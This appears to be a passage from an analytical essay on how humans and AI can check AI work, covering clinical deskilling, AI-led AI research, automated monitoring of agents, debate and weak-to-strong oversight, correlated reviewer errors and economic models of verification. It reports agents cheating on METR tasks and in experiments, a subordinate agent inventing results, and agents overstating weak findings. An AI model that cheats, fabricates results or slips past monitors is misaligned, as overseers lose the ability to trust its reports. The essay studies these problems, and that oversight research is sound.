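Experience protected radiologists from some of the AI's errors, but doctors who rely on AI may lose some of the skills that come with experience, or never acquire them. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths that could become cancer. A 2025 study examined endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use AI that highlights these growths on the screen. When the endoscopists worked without the AI, they found growths in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced.

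The study compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. Patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also can't distinguish doctors who have lost the skill from doctors who have got used to waiting for the AI to highlight growths and would recover after a week without it. The findings are a reason to test for loss of skill, which hospitals could do by turning the AI off in randomly chosen sessions.

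These endoscopists had at least learned to work without AI. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) discusses mathematics students who may never do so. He describes a pessimistic view in which a student can't find the error in a derivation if she has never worked through a correct one. His advice to students is to "construct before you delegate" and to delegate only as much as they can check for themselves.

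Osano answers the objection that mathematics survived calculators in schools by pointing to two differences. A calculator does only arithmetic, and does it reliably, so pupils still had to learn more advanced mathematics. An AI can attempt every part of the work, and it presents its wrong answers as confidently as its right ones.

Osano recognises that his argument is stronger for some kinds of checking than for others. If an AI claims that the integral of 2x cos(x²) is sin(x²) + C, a student who could never have found this can check it by differentiating sin(x²) and getting 2x cos(x²) back. But to notice that the AI has chosen the wrong equation to describe how a disease spreads, she has to know what a good model would look like, which people mostly learn by building bad ones. Osano leaves open whether they could learn it another way. Someone might become a good critic of models by studying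 many faulty ones, much as an editor can improve novels without writing any.

The same difference exists in law. A legal assistant can learn in an afternoon to look up whether a case exists, but learning to judge whether a ruling supports an argument takes years of reading rulings. Junior lawyers have traditionally got much of that practice from the research that AI now does. North Carolina's rule that engineers must be able to reproduce an AI's output would at least preserve such practice in engineering.

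Cao fears that there will be fewer good reviewers, even where people still check carefully, because firms that automate junior work will train fewer seniors. He cites research that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. An update in August 2026 by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds at 19 per cent. These figures don't measure anyone's ability to check, and a firm could use the time AI saves to train its remaining juniors better. But it would have to pay for training that used to come free with the work. A hospital would likewise have to let trainees read thousands of scans without AI, more slowly and perhaps less accurately, so that in ten years they can tell when the AI is wrong.

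## AI research: checking the work of AI with other AI

The strongest argument against lasting human verification is that another AI can do the checking. If it does, hospitals won't need doctors who can tell when an AI is wrong. A company can run thousands of copies of an AI reviewer at any hour, and the reviewer can improve as fast as the systems whose work it reviews. It only has to catch more mistakes than people do, and the radiologists who accepted wrong ratings and the lawyers who signed briefs unread show that human checking can be poor.

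AI research is a hard test of this argument. It includes the experiments, code and training methods that companies use to build their next models. AI agents already produce more of this research than people can read. A mistake in it can affect the next model, which may then review other research.

### How much of the research AI does

Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. The 26 per cent figure comes from Anthropic, which acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work in such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI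 R&D work*.

About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor flags roughly 100,000 records of their work a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million records a week. Reading just the flagged records, at ten minutes each, would take more than 400 people working full-time. The monitor checks for dangerous or unwanted actions, so these figures don't measure the quality of the research.

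Fully automated systems can write a research paper for as little as $15, and one produced 100 papers in 228 hours. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, concludes that AI can often produce plausible research faster than it can show that the research is correct.

### Research with a score

AI agents do research best when someone has already defined a numerical measure of the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults of language models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong, and chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each fault. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model, tried each for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

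The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.9 afterwards, the method has closed 0.3/0.4, or 75 per cent, of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean. A method that closes 75 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore gets

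(0.75 × 0.75 × 0)^(1/3) = 0,

although the ordinary average would be 50 per cent. This stops an agent from succeeding on one test by neglecting the others.

For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement didn't carry over when the agents worked from only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed one. Giving agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

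The contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would be about 5 points too high. Testing the winner on a fresh benchmark helps correct for this, because the new questions weren't used to choose it.

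People still had to decide what to measure. Anthropic cautions that such evaluations are only a proxy for real-world misbehaviour, and that the study didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The approach may still reach commercial models soon. In an early trial, an agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and brought it close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

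### Research that experts have to judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research without a target score. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed in character. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

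The agents did all the engineering the research needed, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. People had to fix only a bug in the software that ran the agents. The authors still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and they presented weak negative results as findings. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

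The agents also had AI reviewers. One read each draft as a conference referee would, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later raised, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them among minor complaints. Its usual verdict, "weak reject", was also milder than theirs. An outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. The agents mostly responded to serious criticism by adding caveats.

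Kirgis and colleagues couldn't establish how accurate the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Having it also review the two papers by the human authors would be a first step toward measuring its accuracy. AI checks worked better on narrower questions. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check, caught all five.

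Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Human reviewers are inconsistent too, and when NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But these problems are unlikely to explain scores this low, and a second attempt at one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

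### Three estimates from the same runs

Even tasks with an automatic score can require someone to decide what counts as success. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon depends on how it counts the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
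| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

An AI could find most of the cheating and apply whichever rule METR chose for scoring it, but the right rule depends on the purpose of the measurement. A manager who wants to know how much work to hand over should count a forbidden solution as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model can do may find 11.3 hours too low, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. To address this second question, METR used benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far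 beyond the state of the art.

### What experiments can settle

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains differences like these by how people evaluate research. In an essay on automating alignment research, he is most optimistic about work that people can check by experiment or with formal methods such as proofs. Research is easiest to evaluate when the aim is simply to raise a number. Conceptual research is harder, because often the only way to evaluate it is to think about the argument. For example, if somebody argues that a training method will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist, nobody can yet run an experiment to check.

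The ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied are among the easier ones to detect. The papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues reported experiments, but judging them also took conceptual work. An experiment can show that six signals fail to detect a change in the data, but deciding whether those failures justify concluding that no signal will work requires assessing the argument. One of the authors, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

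Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating research from evaluating the process that produced it. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper usually has good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so the paper itself needs closer checking. This is a problem for conceptual research, because experts disagree about which existing work is good, and an AI trained to predict their verdicts would have no consensus to learn.

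He hopes AI can first do a great deal of experimental research and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. That order seems sensible, but it could still leave people with arguments that no experiment can test.

### Critics, debates and independent reviews

Suppose an AI reports that a new training method cut a chatbot's false answers from 30 to 10 per cent. A second AI might point out that 40 of the 200 test questions also appear in the training data, which anyone can confirm with a search. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023) bases a plan for supervising AI on the principle from the debate with Wentworth that a flaw is easier to confirm than to find. In an experiment he describes, people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a language model, although the effect was small.

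Leike would repeat this step. People would train an assistant on tasks they can check themselves, then use it to help them check harder tasks, and so on. If proving a bug requires a long, complicated test, another assistant can look for mistakes in the test. The main difficulty, which he acknowledged, is that people soon depend on assistants for work they can't evaluate directly, and it is hard to know when to trust them. Some flaws are also difficult to confirm even after a critic points them out. If the critic says the 200 questions are unlike those users ask, for example, searching the training data won't show whether that's true.

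In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One could argue that the chatbot has improved and the other that the repeated questions explain the result. Each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

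Those debaters could easily share their advantage by quoting the story. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks where everyone had the same information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A debate over whether an experiment was worth doing is more like those tasks.

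Several models can also review the report separately, and the company can accept it only if they all approve. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) recommends this for software, ideally with reviewers that are based on different models and trained to flag uncertainty. People don't have to read most of the work, so the method can handle almost any volume, but it relies on the reviewers missing different mistakes.

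### Correlated errors

Checkers make *correlated errors* when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose a batch of research contains 1,000 faults, and each of two AI reviewers misses 100 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 10 per cent of the faults the first missed, so 10 faults, or 1 per cent of the total, get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of the faults the first missed, 60 faults, or 6 per cent of the total, get past both, even though each reviewer still misses only 100.

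Adding more reviewers may not help. The 6 per cent could arise because 58 of the faults are invisible to every model, while each model also misses a random 4.4 per cent of the rest:

| Number of reviewers | Faults missed by all, if errors are independent | Faults missed by all, if 58 are invisible to every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 58 |
| 10 | Almost none | 58 |

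Correlated errors also make the reviewers look better than they are. When 60 faults get past both, each reviewer has found 900, including 860 that both found. A company that doesn't know the total might reason that the second reviewer found 860 of the first's 900 and so catches about 95.6 per cent of all faults. Since the second reviewer found 900, the company would estimate the total at about 942. The two reviewers have found 940 between them, so the company would think only two faults remain, when there are 60. The economist Christian Catalini and colleagues claim more broadly that AI checking gives false confidence.

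There is good evidence that language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if each had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves.

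This 60 per cent is how often two models that are both wrong choose the same answer, whereas the 60 per cent in the example is how often the second reviewer misses a fault that the first has missed. The studies also used test questions, so they don't show how often models overlook the same flaw in a research paper. A company could measure this by planting flaws in papers.

Similar training is one likely cause. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a model that has consistently learned an error will repeat it however many times someone asks. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both for the agents that proposed methods and for the monitors that checked their code and write-ups. They detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, but the monitors could have missed a kind of fault that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. The unseen benchmark is a more independent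 check where a fixed rule scores the answers, but language models grade the answers on some benchmarks.

People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

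Even a fairly poor human reviewer can be useful, because a person's mistakes may still differ from an AI's. Suppose a person misses 30 per cent of faults, three times as many as an AI, and that the two miss faults independently of each other. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent, half of what the two correlated AIs miss. This advantage shrinks if the person sees the AI's verdict first and follows it, as many of the radiologists did. A proof checker or a repeated experiment can offer similar independence, often for less money.

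### When the checker is weaker than the producer

A company could reduce correlated errors by using an older or quite different model as the reviewer, but that model may be too weak to follow the work. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how much this weakness matters. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one model supervises another, and rated the models' abilities with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven.

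They then considered a chain of supervisors, much like Leike's assistants, in which each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debates and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three games, with lower rates for larger gaps. In these games the stronger model tries to defeat its supervisor. A model that tries to do its task well but makes mistakes should be easier to supervise, so the figures are not a forecast of how often ordinary AI review will fail.

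A newer experiment gives some grounds for hope. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes attempts to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher, as people might one day have to teach systems more capable than themselves. The researchers compared the teacher's performance with the best the strong model could do, and measured how much of that gap the training closed. For example, if the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80, training that brings the strong model to 75 closes three quarters of the gap.

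Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. Nine Claude agents then closed 97 per cent in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. On tasks the agents hadn't worked on, their best method closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's normal training system. Anthropic tested only one idea and scored it in a simple way, so other methods might still transfer.

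Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them. It says that AI's ideas may become much harder for people to verify, and that automated researchers will need tests they can't tamper with and humans to inspect their results and methods.

### Whether people should check at all

Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, thinks people should mostly stop checking AI's work. His rule, from a blog post, is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". A careful reader needs a few hours for one paper, and an AI can draft 50 in that time. Reviewers who can't keep up start to cut corners and eventually approve work without reading it. Their approval then looks like a safeguard but isn't one, like the second signatures on the Mississippi court filings. Human code review has already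 become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Monperrus is more convincing about the weakness of human review than about the strength of AI review. Much of his evidence comes from agents' scores on SWE-bench, the family of programming tests that includes the flawed set OpenAI audited. Those scores measure how often an agent can repair a program, but not how well it can judge someone else's repair. He also accepts that the model family that wrote the code may miss its own typical faults, and he suggests specialised reviewers for security.

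People can also estimate how often an AI's research is wrong by checking a random sample. If 1 per cent of its reports were seriously wrong, the chance of finding none of those among 300 chosen at random would be about 5 per cent. Experts who find no serious error in 300 reports can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent are seriously wrong, whether the AI wrote ten thousand or ten million. Twenty experts, each reading one report a day, could check the sample in three working weeks. But they have to be able to recognise the errors, and they still wouldn't know which of the unread reports are wrong. With ten million reports, an error rate just under 1 per cent would mean almost 100,000 bad ones. That may be acceptable for minor experiments, but before a company changes how it trains its next model, somebody should check the research behind that change.

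Better AI reviewers would not resolve a separate objection, which is the lack of accountability. If five AI systems approve a training method and it causes harm, none of them can pay damages or lose a job. Monperrus concedes that legal and organisational rules are written for a named human decision-maker and that automated approval leaves a gap. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architectures and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. This makes his position in the paper more moderate than the rule in his blog post.

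However, accountability doesn't require someone to read everything. Car manufacturers are responsible for cars that no manager has inspected, and an AI company could accept responsibility for research that only AI had reviewed. The company would need someone who can stop the work, decides how much evidence is enough, and loses something if the decision is bad. That person could rely on AI reviewers if she knew how often they miss serious faults, which she would have to find out by some means other than asking them.

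A company may use one AI model to review the research behind the next. If a flawed training method makes the first model worse at noticing weak evidence, the flaw may persist even though nobody intended it. The company could guard against this by testing every new reviewer on papers kept out of its training data, including some with known faults and some that are sound. People would have to establish which papers are sound and keep adding new ones as the research changes.

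## Why checking falls behind, and which domains need people longest

AI research is hard to check because nobody has fully written down what makes a research question worth pursuing, a flawed training method may cause harm only in a later model, and experts can read only a few reports a day. Other fields share some of these difficulties, and better AI would reduce some of them much more than others.

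### Five causes of lag

An incomplete specification slows checking because the checker has to work out what people wanted as well as what the output does. This affects laws most, since legislators sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose. It also affects conceptual research, new software and any building whose client hasn't said how they will use it. It hardly affects a proof when everyone agrees on the definitions, though it was a serious problem for Yang–Mills theory. Faster AI can make the problem worse, because each output may raise a question that nobody had considered, such as the one about free water in Porto Alegre.

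It often takes a long time to find out whether a medicine or a law works. Some errors are quicker to catch. A court can find out within minutes whether a cited case exists, and a biopsy can settle a false alarm on a mammogram within days. But a cancer that the radiologist missed may not show for a year or more.

Some outputs are too long or too strange for a person to follow, such as the Yang–Mills proof or a bill with a thousand special cases. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that even ordinary research papers are harder to check than they need to be. An author knows which evidence supports which claim, but a paper presents these links in linear prose, so every reader has to reconstruct them. If recording the links takes the author three hours and saves each of 12 readers half an hour, the total work falls by three hours. Ma has built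 a prototype for such records but has not fully tested whether they save time. Lean proofs are the most complete records of this kind, since they include every step. AI will probably help more with this cause of slow checking than with the others, because it can also write the records.

People can't learn from experience how far to trust an AI when there are few comparable cases. Radiologists read thousands of similar mammograms, but most dams have a unique design, and a drug that acts on a new target has no similar drugs to compare it with.

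Wherever a person has to look at each output, the time people have limits how much can be checked. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, reaches the general result that when checking costs much more than generating, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how much one can check. A small example shows why. Suppose a laboratory has $10,000, and each candidate costs $1 to generate and $99 to check. It can afford to generate and check 100 candidates, and if AI makes generation free, that number rises only to 101.

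Because AI makes work easy to produce, reviewers also have more bad work to read. Ma points out that writing a plausible paper used to take enough effort to keep many worthless papers from reaching reviewers. In October 2025 a leading preprint repository stopped accepting computer science survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made papers without new results so easy to write.

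All five causes operate in lawmaking. With invented citations in court filings, human time is almost the only one.

### A model of two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the race between producing and checking into an economic model. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work autonomously on many kinds of task.) They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate, i = 0, to the hardest, i = 1. The core version of the model has two formulas:

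cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can reuse, so doubling K halves the cost of automating every task. The expert who checks the work earns a wage w and has accumulated experience S, and t is the time until the ground truth appears. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee how something will turn out. Firms give a task to AI when automating it costs less than the wage, and they can afford to check it when checking costs less than a budget B. This creates four zones:

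| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than the wage** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **AI costs more than the wage** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Two tasks could be equally hard to automate (i = 0.8) but differ in how long errors take to appear, with 4 units of time for one and 10 for the other. If the wage is 1 and the expert's experience is 2, checking costs 2 for the first task and 5 for the second. A budget of 3 would cover checking only the first.

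When K is 0.5, automating either task costs 1.6, so people do both. The quick task is then in the artisan zone and the slow one is in the tacit zone. When K doubles, automation costs only 0.8 and firms hand both tasks to AI. The quick task moves to the safe zone, but the slow one moves to the runaway risk zone, where firms use work they can't afford to check. If juniors then get too little practice and experience falls from 2 to 1, checking the quick task costs 4, and that task moves to the runaway risk zone too.

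Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap between what AI can do and what people can realistically check tends to widen. Computing power keeps growing while people's time stays limited, and automating junior work gives people fewer chances to gain the experience that checking requires. When experts correct AI, they also produce records that companies use to automate more of the experts' work.

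The working paper by Catalini and colleagues presents a model, not a measurement, and the widening gap follows largely from formulas in which the cost of automating any task can fall towards zero while people remain the checkers. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray repeats two figures they give for the speed of AI's progress. The accuracy of AI coding tools on SWE-bench rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent in a year, and the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling. Both figures come mainly from tasks that a program can score, and neither measures the cost of checking.

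The formula for the cost of checking is also crude. It counts the expert's wage for the whole time until the output is shown to be right or wrong, because the expert is answerable for it until then. For a year-long drug trial, this overstates the work of checking, although the delay has drawbacks of its own. The formula also has no separate term for the output's length, so a one-page proof and a thousand-page proof cost the same to check if their errors would come to light equally soon.

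Whether AI output gets checked depends on how much a firm is willing to spend on checking, as well as on what a check costs. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents another theoretical model, in which workers choose whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. In this model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can cause an abrupt switch from checked to unchecked use. Suppose a check costs $10 and catches every error, and an undetected error costs the firm $500. If the AI is wrong 3 per cent of the time, an unchecked output costs the firm $15 on average, so it checks. If a better AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the average cost is only $5, so the firm stops checking. Customers then receive more errors than before, even though the AI has improved. If each error also costs customers $5,000 that the firm doesn't have to pay, stopping saves the firm an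 average of $5 per output but costs customers an average of $50.

### Can AI make checking cheap?

The model's gloomy forecast depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can automate checking both cheaply and well. In a fuller version of their formula, Catalini and colleagues let a firm replace the expert with an AI checker whose cost falls to almost nothing as computing power grows. But they assume that the checker shares the blind spots of the AI that produced the work, and they multiply the rate at which AI drifts away from what people want by a penalty much greater than 1. They didn't measure this penalty, and the forecast would be very different if it were small.

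Recent experiments support them on cost. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71, at about 30 cents a paper. In programming, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) found that having an AI check every step of a coding agent's work multiplied the total cost by 2.1 to 3.9. This is a lot for a firm that runs agents all day, but in many cases it would still be cheap compared with a programmer's wage, and the cost should fall as AI gets cheaper.

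The quality of AI checking is less reassuring. Together, the systems Litvak tested found 93 of the 100 errors. If each had missed errors at random, together they would almost certainly have found all 100. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. In one paper he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that they might not have.

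Automated reviews can also create a lot of work for people. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak didn't establish how many of the comments that matched no planted error were valid. If a person needed five minutes to assess each comment, one paper's comments would take more than four hours on average.

AI checkers do worse on some harder material. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), they examined mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight attempts, the checkers missed about 40 per cent of the known errors and reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which AI judges were right less than 55 per cent of the time and were weakest at verifying evidence.

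There is also some evidence on shared blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes are worth about as much as those of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Even an endless supply of such judges would be worth no more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

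These studies measured errors that checkers share with one another. The penalty in the economic model applies to errors that a checker shares with the producer, which may be more or less common. Kohli also chose questions on which people often disagree, so shared errors may be rarer where the answer is clear.

Extra systems helped a lot in Litvak's experiment, where they searched for errors, but little in Kohli's, where they voted. Most judges have to be right for a vote to succeed, while a search needs only one to notice each error, as long as somebody can confirm it. The assumption of a large penalty therefore looks reasonable for now where AI has to show that nothing is missing, but less so where it only has to find mistakes that are easy to confirm.

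Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance, partly because every paper needs its own check and partly because people who profit from plausible but worthless papers can keep producing them with cheap models. But separate checks are hardly an obstacle at 30 cents each, and a journal could run the same checker on every submission, whoever wrote it. A bigger problem is the time people need to confirm what the checker reports.

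### How many clean cases are enough?

People can also save time by checking fewer outputs once they know that errors are rare. Suppose an AI fails in a share p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

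p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, after n cases without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, showing this takes about 47,000 cases in total.

A software firm that processes card payments might collect 30,000 cases in a day. A legislature that passes 200 statutes a year would need 150 years to collect as many, and statutes on subjects as different as fishing quotas and pension reform are hardly comparable.

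The legislature might not need such a low failure rate. If one in 20 statutes written by people contained a serious drafting error, 60 clean statutes in a row would be enough to show that an AI does better, and the legislature would pass that many in under four months. But an AI that fails only once in 100 statutes would have a 55 per cent chance of getting through 60 without a failure. The legislature would also have to wait long enough for any errors in those statutes to appear.

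A clean record means little if people don't notice failures. If they notice only one in ten, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 300,000 clean cases. The cases also have to be independent. Thirty thousand payments of the same amount between the same two banks may test little more than one payment does.

When a new model replaces an old one, its reliability may have to be established from scratch. If the legislature replaces its drafting AI every six months, each model will draft about 100 statutes, and even a perfect record will show only that the model's failure rate is below about 3 per cent.

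Optimists can reply that tests on past or simulated cases also provide evidence about a new model. The payment firm can run the model on last month's transactions and compare the results before any customer uses it. Engineers can test a model on 10,000 simulated bridges, and good results are some evidence that it will do well on the next real one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often simulations have agreed with physical tests. If ten simulated cases are worth one real case, 300,000 of them can replace the 30,000 real cases, but somebody has to justify that ratio. Engineers can use physical tests to do so. Legislators have much less to go on, because a new model can redraft an old statute but nobody can observe what its version would have done.

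### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in several ways that affect how soon people can stop checking:

| Case | What settles correctness | How soon errors show | How many comparable cases | Can people undo an error? | Who must authorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Lean for the logic, specialists for the statement | At once for the logic, later for the statement | Many | Usually, by withdrawing the result | Nobody by law, though journals and prize committees decide what to accept |
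| Software | Tests and use | Seconds to years | Very many for popular programs, few for custom ones | Usually, but not leaked data | The company that releases it |
| Engineering designs | Calculations, physical tests and how the structure performs | During design or decades later | Many for standard parts, few for large structures | On paper, but not after a collapse | A licensed engineer and often a building authority |
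| Medicines | Trials and reports after approval | Weeks to decades | Many patients, but few similar drugs | Sales can stop, but some harm is permanent | A medicines regulator |
| Laws | Partly logic and evidence, partly political choice | At once for a broken cross-reference, years for many effects | Few | The legislature can repeal them, but not all their effects | A legislature, or an agency it has empowered |
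| Court filings | Legal databases for citations, judges for arguments | Minutes, if somebody looks | Very many | Usually, but a client may lose the case | The lawyer who signs |
| Medical scans | Biopsies and later illness | Days to years | Very many | Often for a false alarm, not always for a missed cancer | The responsible doctor or hospital |
| AI research | Repeated experiments and expert judgement | Hours to years | Many scored experiments, few major changes in training | More easily before a model's release than after | The company |

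The table supports different orders for the three jobs of a human check. These rankings are judgements and not measurements, and neighbouring entries could easily change places. For finding errors, the fields below run from the one likely to need people longest to the one likely to need them least:

1. In medicines, people have to take a new drug before anyone knows what it does to them, even if AI analyses the results. This would change if predictions matched the results of many trials, including trials of drugs with new targets.
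2. In lawmaking, opponents and the people a bill affects may notice consequences that its drafters never considered. They would matter less if AI forecasts of the effects of many earlier laws had proved accurate.
3. In AI research, experts still judge open-ended work better than AI reviewers do. It would move down the list if AI reviewers regularly found planted flaws that experts missed, without many false alarms.
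4. In engineering, someone has to notice that the ground or the intended use differs from what the design assumes. AI could take over if it could inspect sites and question clients at least as reliably as engineers do.
5. In custom software, somebody who knows the firm's rules has to look at the results. Complete written rules and good tests would move such programs close to the bottom of the list, where many popular programs may soon be.
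6. In medical scans, hospitals have many cases and eventually learn which patients were ill. Trials that compare AI alone with AI and a radiologist together could end the need for a second reading, or show that it should stay.
7. In court filings, programs can already look up citations, but lawyers still have to judge whether a ruling supports an argument. They could stop once tests showed that AI misreads rulings less often than they do.
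8. In mathematics, Lean has already taken over the checking of logic wherever a formal proof exists. A serious fault in Lean's kernel would bring people back, at least for a while.

People will probably have to judge whether AI was asked for the right thing for longest in lawmaking, because they want incompatible things. A legislature could reduce this work sooner for minor rules by letting AI choose within narrow limits. AI research comes next, since somebody has to decide what is worth finding out. People would have less to do there if they agreed on measures of progress that held up when AI tried to maximise them. In medicine, patients and doctors will keep deciding which benefits justify which risks, unless patients come to trust an AI that has learned their preferences. Clients for structures and custom software may delegate more of the detail if AI's guesses about their needs repeatedly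 turn out to be right. Mathematicians will have fewer statements to check as libraries of agreed definitions grow. Scans and court filings will probably need this judgment for the shortest time, because each new one has much the same purpose as the one before. A hospital would have to reconsider how many false alarms it accepts only if treatments or patients changed.

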